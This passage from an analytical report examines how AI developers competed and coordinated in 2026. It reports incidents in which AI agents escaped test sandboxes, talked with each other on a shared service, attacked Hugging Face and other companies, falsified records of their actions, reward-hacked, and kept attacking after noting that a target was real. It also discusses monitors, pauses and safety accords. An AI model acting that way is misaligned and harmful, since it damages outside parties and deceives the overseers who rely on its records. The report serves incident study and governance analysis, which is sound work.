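The two-firm example from the start shows how a common owner could help. When a disaster costs each firm 10, a race reduces the firms' combined value from 10 to 6. An investor who owned 14% of both would lose 0.56. If only one firm goes fast, their combined value falls to 7, so an investor with no other business with the firms would want both to hold back.

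A powerful common owner could end the prisoner's dilemma. If each firm counted at least a third of the other's payoff as its own, it would do best to hold back when its rival was careful. But Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic that they could use to bring this about.

These investors also sell computing power. An investor would prefer a race between the two firms if it raised the investor's profits from chips and cloud services by more than 0.56. Because the investor's stakes in the firms are so small, a modest increase in sales can outweigh the loss on its shares. The calculation leaves out the damage a disaster would do to the supplier's other business, which for Amazon or Nvidia could be worth far more than its stake in any developer. A supplier that took this risk seriously would have a much stronger reason to demand caution.

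Index funds have a clearer interest in avoiding disaster than chip suppliers do, because they would lose money in any disaster that hurt the whole market and they don't sell chips themselves. Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100 index 15 trading days after listing, and funds that track the index would then own it together with Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. However, these funds would have very little power over a company that its founders control.

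Suppliers could set safety conditions in their contracts, such as requiring outside tests before they deliver more computing power. Neither Google nor Amazon is publicly known to have done this. Amazon and Microsoft could also help verify an agreement to slow down, because both rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic. They might notice a sudden increase in use long before a rival saw a new model.

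However, the supplier might need to look closely at a developer's work to tell training apart from ordinary customer use. This would give it the sort of sensitive information the Federal Trade Commission's staff worried about. Amazon and Microsoft also make AI models and would lose sales if the agreement worked, so it would be safer to give their usage records to an embedded evaluator.

Shared suppliers can also spread failures. A security breach at one cloud company could expose models from several developers, and some of the 2026 failures came through a shared testing contractor. Anthropic and most of its rivals depend on TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan. An interruption there would slow many developers at once, but without the agreement or safety work that would make a slowdown useful.

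### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets customers choose among models from competing developers. In its prospectus earlier in 2026, SpaceX disclosed a $60 billion option on Cursor and a $45 billion computing deal with Anthropic, according to a secondhand summary by Tech Jack Solutions. SpaceX later bought Cursor, and by October its deal with Anthropic had grown to as much as $120.5 billion.

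On 28 August, OpenAI responded to the purchase by announcing that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives 12 November as the proposed cut-off date. OpenAI would lose some sales, but Cursor's new owner trains competing models, and a tool like Cursor can collect useful training data by recording which suggestions programmers accept and which they correct. Anthropic had acted on a similar concern when it withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025.

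Anthropic is in a much weaker position to copy OpenAI. In October it still named SpaceX among the few customers that provide much of its revenue, probably in large part because Cursor buys so much access to Claude. It also needs SpaceX's chips. Its continued business with SpaceX is therefore poor evidence of trust.

If SpaceX broke a safety agreement, this dependence would make it hard for Anthropic to retaliate by withdrawing Claude, because Anthropic might lose both a major customer and a major supplier. SpaceX would also have a lot to lose if the relationship ended, including $3.1 billion a month. Both companies therefore have good reasons to avoid a commercial fight, but those reasons would hold even if both neglected safety.

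### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share open-weight models, data and software. On 3 September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, according to The Next Web. The deal gives the leading supplier of AI chips control of a service that many of its customers and competitors use.

Outsiders can check part of Nvidia's promise. They would quickly notice if Hugging Face removed rivals' models or started charging for downloads. They would find it harder to tell whether Hugging Face's software was gradually coming to work better on Nvidia's chips than on AMD's or Google's. Developers could move their models elsewhere, but they would have to persuade their users to follow.

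The purchase of Hugging Face also gives Nvidia a direct interest in OpenAI's safety practices, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Another break-in under Nvidia's ownership could hurt Nvidia both as Hugging Face's owner and as an investor in OpenAI. Nvidia could use its position as a chip supplier to ask for better containment. But it may be reluctant to ask for anything that would slow OpenAI down, because it agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, more than twice the price of Hugging Face, and it sells more chips as OpenAI grows.

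## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computers. Nearly all of the breaches happened while a developer or its contractor was testing how well a model could hack. These breaches are some of the best evidence of how one developer's failure can affect others and how rivals respond when several of them fail at about the same time.

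### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find and exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden text called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out the safeguards it uses in its products. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate the agent from the internet and from other agents. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

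Some of the tasks were impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. On 8 July, a stuck agent found a way to leave messages in a service that supplied all the agents with software, and others began to reply.

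Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board by 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

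Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they reasoned that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found the flags, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. Some agents refused to take part when they saw what the others were doing.

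OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says agents ran their own code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's users, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They also obtained passwords and keys to other internal systems, and copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but it never went into use. Agents also used an account on another company's service and broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal.

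OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get around the block on internet access, and around this time an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents using the shared service to communicate, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have had administrator-level control of the service, and repair it |
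| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack, and it tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in public |

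OpenAI announced the connection within a day of discovering it, but Hugging Face had by then contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI already used software to monitor agents' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

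There is no public evidence that OpenAI skipped precautions to keep up with a rival. It resumed testing two days after finding a serious compromise, which looks hurried, but it attributes its slow response to gaps in monitoring and to staff who did not pass on what they had seen.

The outside investigation can't settle the question because it did not cover how OpenAI handled the warnings. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential information from the report. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They acknowledge that their reluctance to discourage companies from inviting future investigators affected some drafting decisions. Their findings on the number of agents and the motive are fairly solid because they read the agents' messages, but the history of missed warnings comes only from OpenAI.

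### The breaches in tests run by Irregular

Irregular, a company with offices in Israel and the United States, builds hacking tests for several frontier developers. It was involved in the breaches that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed after the Hugging Face attack, and in a separate breach by an OpenAI model. It had no known part in the Hugging Face attack itself, which took place in OpenAI's own test environment.

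| Developer | Public disclosure | Irregular's test? | What went wrong with the set-up | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 21 July | No | Agents used unknown flaws to leave a closed sandbox | Break-in at Hugging Face and use of other outside systems |
| OpenAI (separate case) | By 7 August | Yes | Internet connection left open | Break-in at one website |
| Anthropic | 30 July, with a fourth case in September | Yes, all four | Internet connection left open, though the model was told it had none | Break-ins at several organisations |
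| Meta | 5 August | Yes | Internet connection left open | One company's internal systems altered |
| Google | 18 September | Yes | Internet connection left open | Break-ins at three companies |

Anthropic has published by far the most about its cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to search 141,006 test runs. Anthropic started the search on 23 July, had found three incidents by the next day, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions.

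In one incident, a fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database containing several hundred rows. In all four runs it wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

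Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models. In September it revised that view, finding that the models had tended to read evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, and had been willing to cause harm to complete it. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued when the researchers reran the same situation.

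The September assessment also added the fourth incident, a January case involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A fifth case suggests that closing the internet connection would not have been enough by itself. In August, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

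Meta said much less. Reuters (2026) reported that it blamed an error by Irregular, and Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. An unnamed person quoted by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had altered the other company's internal systems.

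Google said nothing in public until the Wall Street Journal reported its case. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it found online. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's argument that it didn't need to announce this because Gemini had stopped by itself each time, which meant the safety measures had worked. Google made sure that the three companies knew. But Anthropic's research model also stopped by itself, and only rerunning the situation showed how unreliable that was. Google has not published a comparable check.

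Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the company unintentionally left internet access open, which led some models to attack real systems. Irregular has not published the total number of incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the statement omitted this number and added nothing to what the developers had already disclosed. Other developers could therefore have been affected without the public knowing.

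### How one developer's failure reaches others

**Direct harm to a partner** is the best documented. OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating separately when they found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack. The known harm fell on Hugging Face and a few other outside organisations. There is no evidence that the agents damaged a rival's models. However, many developers distribute models through Hugging Face, and an attacker with similar access could have tried to tamper with them.

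The evidence for **a shared contractor** is almost as strong, because Irregular and all four developers agree that its tests had unintended internet access. Irregular also says Google's case had the same problem as the others. Strictly speaking, this was one supplier's mistake that affected several developers. But Anthropic had a chance to catch it in January, when its model made the earliest known breach. If Anthropic or Irregular had noticed then, Irregular could have closed the connection before Gemini broke into three companies in May.

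Sharing a tester makes developers more likely to be exposed at the same time, though it doesn't raise the risk to any one developer. Suppose four developers each hire a different tester, and each tester has a 10% chance of leaving a network open. The chance that all four developers are exposed at once is 1 in 10,000. If they all hire the same tester, it is 1 in 10. The average number of exposed developers is 0.4 in both cases. Sharing a tester also means that a single repair can protect everyone.

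Some evidence suggests that similar training produces similar faults, but it is incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic both suspect reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test systems became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that training had rewarded these attempts.

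Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of practice tasks that allowed cheating, all taken from its real training work. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far.

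This is good evidence that flawed practice tasks can cause such behaviour, but weaker evidence that they did so in July. In the experiment, another language model simulated everything outside the tested model. When Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it could not find a single cause, and such reasoning had not become more common during training. The behaviour also differed, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together while each Claude model acted alone. Hacking tests may simply bring out recklessness in any capable model, because they reward persistence and looking for ways around obstacles.

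If the faults do have a common origin, developers can learn about their own models from a rival's accident. Anthropic treated OpenAI's disclosure this way and within three days had found three breaches of its own.

**A common public or legal response** has the weakest evidence so far. On 30 September, Reuters reported that a Federal Trade Commission official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed breaches by then, but Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack did not cause the investigation, though it may have given the agency more to ask about.

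The investigation shows that a regulator is willing to examine the developers as a group, but it had not led to any known penalty or rule when the official confirmed it. In September, President Trump rejected limits on AI development because he was more worried about losing the American lead over China. It is reasonable to fear that one company's accident will bring strict rules for everyone, but these breaches had not yet done so.

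### The August pauses and what the companies told each other

OpenAI responded by halting work well beyond the test itself. It stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and had ended all training and use of the research model by 25 July. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and moved staff to security and safety work. In its account of the pause, OpenAI said that many other training and testing jobs would stay on hold until they met stricter security requirements, and that it would prioritise restarting safety research.

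OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said the cost and delay of its response were significant. It took the new measures partly because of the attack and partly because it was worried about the hacking ability of its next model, Astra. It still released Astra in early September. The two-week pause was much shorter than the median lead on Epoch AI's index.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. It soon resumed the tests it ran itself but kept those run by outside testers on hold until the testers had stronger safeguards. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and some of that training was still paused on 31 August. Before it discovered the breaches, it had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April because it was creating tasks faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks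 for faults such as opportunities to cheat. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse accidents, which is plausible but hard to prove.

The two companies' pauses overlapped, but there is no sign that either depended on the other. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic revealed its pause only on 31 August, two weeks after OpenAI announced its own. Unless Anthropic had told OpenAI privately, its pause could not have reassured OpenAI. In an assurance game, a firm that holds back without telling its rival gives up some speed without gaining the rival's trust.

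Anthropic drew much the same distinction. It described its August measures as pacing within a single company, and said that pacing across the industry would require governments and companies to coordinate in a way that outsiders could verify. Proposals for a coordinated slowdown followed in the autumn.

The companies did share warnings. OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic then alerted Irregular, which says it informed all the affected developers in late July. OpenAI learned of its own separate breach, and of related incidents, from Irregular's findings. OpenAI also reported the flaws its agents had exploited to the software's maker, which could then protect its other customers. Anthropic built its simulations using details OpenAI had published, and thanked OpenAI for them.

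Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow new rules. Testers should keep the network closed by default and check it before each test. They should make sure each task has a solution, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor it in real time so they can stop it. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as trusted by the top AI labs, so better practices at Irregular should also protect Anthropic's competitors.

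Competition may also have led developers to give outside investigators more access after incidents. OpenAI gave METR's investigators six days at its offices. In September, Anthropic agreed to an investigation of at least eight weeks and permitted its employees to share confidential information. METR had meanwhile called for independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and to assess whether the planned fixes would work (The Decoder). Neither Google nor Meta is publicly known to have invited a similar investigation.

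The shock produced useful warnings and mostly separate repairs. Each developer fixed its own systems and decided for itself how long to pause and how much to reveal. Sharing the warnings required little sacrifice, because a fault in a contractor's network is not a commercial secret. In August, the companies did not make their pauses depend on each other, which would have required each to check what the other was doing.

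### What nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators faced a similar problem in 1979. On 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake without serious consequences, but nobody had passed a clear warning to the staff at Three Mile Island.

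In December 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company running a commercial reactor in the United States joined. INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, regularly inspect and grade each plant. The institute also collects fault reports and sends the lessons to all its members. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies knew that another accident at any plant could turn the public against them all.

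INPO kept its grades out of the press, but company heads could see how their plants compared, and a poor grade could make insurance more expensive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can shut a plant down, also backed INPO. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's repeated criticism had little effect until 1987, when the regulator closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its management was at fault, and the company's top executives left the following year.

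| | Nuclear operators with INPO | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every company running a commercial reactor | Six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, without xAI or any Chinese developer |
| Inspection | Regular visits by teams that can see the whole plant | Occasional investigations by invitation, within limits the company agrees to |
| Sharing of faults | A standing system that sends lessons to all operators | A voluntary agreement in the Forum, public posts and warnings from a contractor |
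| Pressure to improve | Peer comparison, insurance costs and a regulator that can close a plant | Publicity, lawsuits and possible action by existing agencies |
| Commercial rivalry | Mostly local monopolies with regulated prices | Direct competition for customers and staff |

AI developers already have some of what INPO needed. They share a hazard, several of them have now had similar accidents, and METR has shown that outsiders can investigate such an accident in useful detail. The US government has also shown that it can take models off the market, by temporarily suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But it used export controls to do so, and no federal agency licenses frontier models or regularly inspects how developers train and test them.

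The biggest difference is that AI developers are rivals. A utility in Ohio lost almost nothing by telling one in Pennsylvania about a bad valve, because they served different customers. An AI developer that explains why its model misbehaved may also reveal how it trains models. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let its outside investigators publish only thirty excerpts of its agents' original reasoning, and removed some numbers. An institute for AI would probably need its own staff, because staff on loan from competitors would learn too much. Its own staff could see the confidential evidence and pass on only the safety lesson.

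The comparison is limited as evidence. American plants ran much more reliably in the two decades after Three Mile Island, but the regulator was also tightening its rules, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO. Reactors also change slowly, which gives inspectors time to learn what a well-run plant looks like. AI developers could probably start sharing fault reports in the same way fairly soon, but the Peach Bottom case suggests that inspections by an industry body would have much more effect if a regulator could act on the findings.

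## The proposals and pauses of September to November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their work and asked their rivals to accept common limits. Neither made its pauses depend on the other's, and there is no sign that any rival slowed down in response. Rivals did copy two easier steps: letting outside evaluators into the company and publishing a score that tracks progress in training.

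### Amodei's first essay and the replies

In July, employees of AI developers published an open letter on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the internet.

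Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers would now have something to study. He thinks an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

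Amodei proposed that every frontier developer accept embedded evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to accepting the evaluators, who would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. He cited banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

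Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too, according to the news agency ANI. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already suggested that slowing down would take help from regulators. Mark Zuckerberg wanted each developer to police itself without needing permission or a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

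None of this slowed the release of new models. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol minutes later. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic. Amodei's essay likewise says pacing doesn't mean stopping training. But rivals could not have told from Anthropic's products that anything had changed.

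OpenAI's safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September evidently left large gaps in what the companies knew about one another. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said the company was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

### What OpenAI stopped in September

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. On either account, OpenAI was reacting to its own models' behaviour, not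 to Anthropic's essay.

OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but did not quantify it. Outsiders can't estimate it from OpenAI's products either. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on Artificial Analysis's index in November, but they don't know when the model would have been ready without the pause.

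On 28 September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but in internal tests it had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to customers seven weeks after the cancellation.

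As with Claude Mythos Preview, rivals could see that the model was not on sale but could not tell whether its developer had slowed down. By late November, OpenAI had an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2 on the company's own measure of training progress.

### The text of the White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to:

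- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure repairs happen.

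The mention of hacking clearly responds to the summer's incidents. None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. The Accord starts from the principle that each company is responsible for its own technology, which is close to Zuckerberg's earlier position against a coordinated slowdown. He signed the Accord and called it a significant positive step.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord specifies no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different examinations. Microsoft, which also trains its own models, did not sign.

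The companies agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices, a provision that could lead to closer cooperation. Altman later presented OpenAI's proposal for common limits as a way of doing this. The text also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to the Greek news site InfoCom, Amodei welcomed the Accord but wants to go further, because a single company that abandons its voluntary commitments can put the public at risk.

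### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus in late October that it had postponed the pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. On 30 November, Amodei wrote in a second essay that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

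Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The company moved dozens of technical employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and planned to move over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Staff also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

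Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model, and recently paused the general release of new ones until it gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called these delays costly. The release pause is less significant than it might seem, because Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks before announcing it.

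Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic gave up nearly half of a typical lead over another American developer. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers, and almost as long as the median time a model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index.

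WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, whose researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. But it would take about 9 to 17 such delays to gain the extra year or two that Amodei wrote about in September.

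The company's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day the essay came out. This is only slight evidence that investors accept restraint, because the company had already disclosed most of the delay in its prospectus and the share price had been swinging widely since the listing.

### Google's autumn releases

Google kept releasing models. It released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, which republishes other sites' articles. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development that alarmed Amodei.

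These releases show that Google did not hold back products, but they are poor evidence about the pace of its training, because Google must have begun training the models well before Anthropic disclosed its delay. Google might have slowed its next training run in November without telling anyone, though that would not have reassured Anthropic.

| Act of restraint | Length | Cost to the developer | Who could check | Who matched it |
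|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, September | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | "Real competitive cost", amount unknown | OpenAI's staff and any evaluators inside | Nobody, as far as is known |
| OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Permanent, but GPT-6.2 came out seven weeks later | Sales of a newer model in the meantime | Anyone could see that it was not on sale | Nobody, as far as is known |
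| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | At least six weeks | Perhaps half of a three-month lead | Anthropic's staff and evaluators inside | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models, by 30 November | Until it detects misuse better | Delayed sales | Anyone, for public releases | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Anthropic keeps new frontier models out of capability research, announced 30 November | 14 days for each model | Slightly slower research | Evaluators who can see how staff use models | Nobody, as far as is known |

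### What embedded evaluators have been able to see

Only a trusted person inside the company can confirm most of the acts in the table. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and METR's findings about Anthropic's speed suggest that such evaluators can learn something useful. METR thought perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI doing AI research. Anthropic let METR publish this result, although it was unflattering for a company that had called for slower progress.

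According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. A rival therefore has to trust METR's judgement because it cannot repeat the analysis. Mowshowitz says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Limited access may be enough to confirm whether a training run has started, but probably not whether a company has slowed down overall.

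### How a waiting period limits self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement could speed up because each new model is better at building the next. Amodei's remedy is a waiting period, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier in research on more capable models. The model may help with safety research during that time, and people can study it before it influences its successor. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

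A fixed wait has little effect while models take months to build, but a large effect if AI makes the process much faster. Suppose a developer can't start building its next model until the previous one is allowed to help:

| Time to build a model without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days (8% longer) | 240 days (33% longer) | 270 days (50% longer) |
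| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 90 days (three times as long) | 120 days (four times as long) |

A 14-day wait would limit a developer to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to six and a 90-day wait to four, however fast AI becomes at building its successors. The rule is therefore well suited to slowing a runaway process, even though it would barely have changed the pace of development in earlier years.

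The example exaggerates the delay because developers can keep using the previous model while they wait, losing only the extra help the new model would have given. A company might avoid the rule by making many small updates, none of which counts as advancing the frontier, or by describing capability research as safety research. Many techniques serve both purposes, so somebody would have to judge difficult cases.

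Anthropic's wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require. The difference fits his argument that a company can show more restraint when its rivals must do the same, though critics may call it inconsistent. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

### What OpenAI's perplexity scores measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different way to set limits on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests comparing developers by how well their models predict text they have not been trained on. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens:

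log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *pᵢ*

perplexity = *e* raised to the power of log-perplexity

The second formula assumes natural logarithms. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 25% and 100% to three correct tokens, its log-perplexity is (0.693 + 1.386 + 0)/3 = 0.693, and its perplexity is 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect model would assign 100% to every correct token, giving a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

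Perplexity therefore can't fall below 1. The values OpenAI published, such as 0.91 for GPT-4, are log-perplexities, which AI researchers also call loss. OpenAI measured them on its internal code. It does not state which logarithm it used, but if it was the natural logarithm, which is usual in the field, the values convert as follows:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
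|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major new results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

The average in the last column is geometric, so a few very bad predictions lower it a lot. Pachocki argues that unexpected abilities have appeared as the score fell, even though the changes look small. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and the important results began once it used a model with a score of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining methods is conceivable as soon as 2027, and he doubts that research on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

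Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, which none of them would cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He did not set the limit or a date for it. He also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

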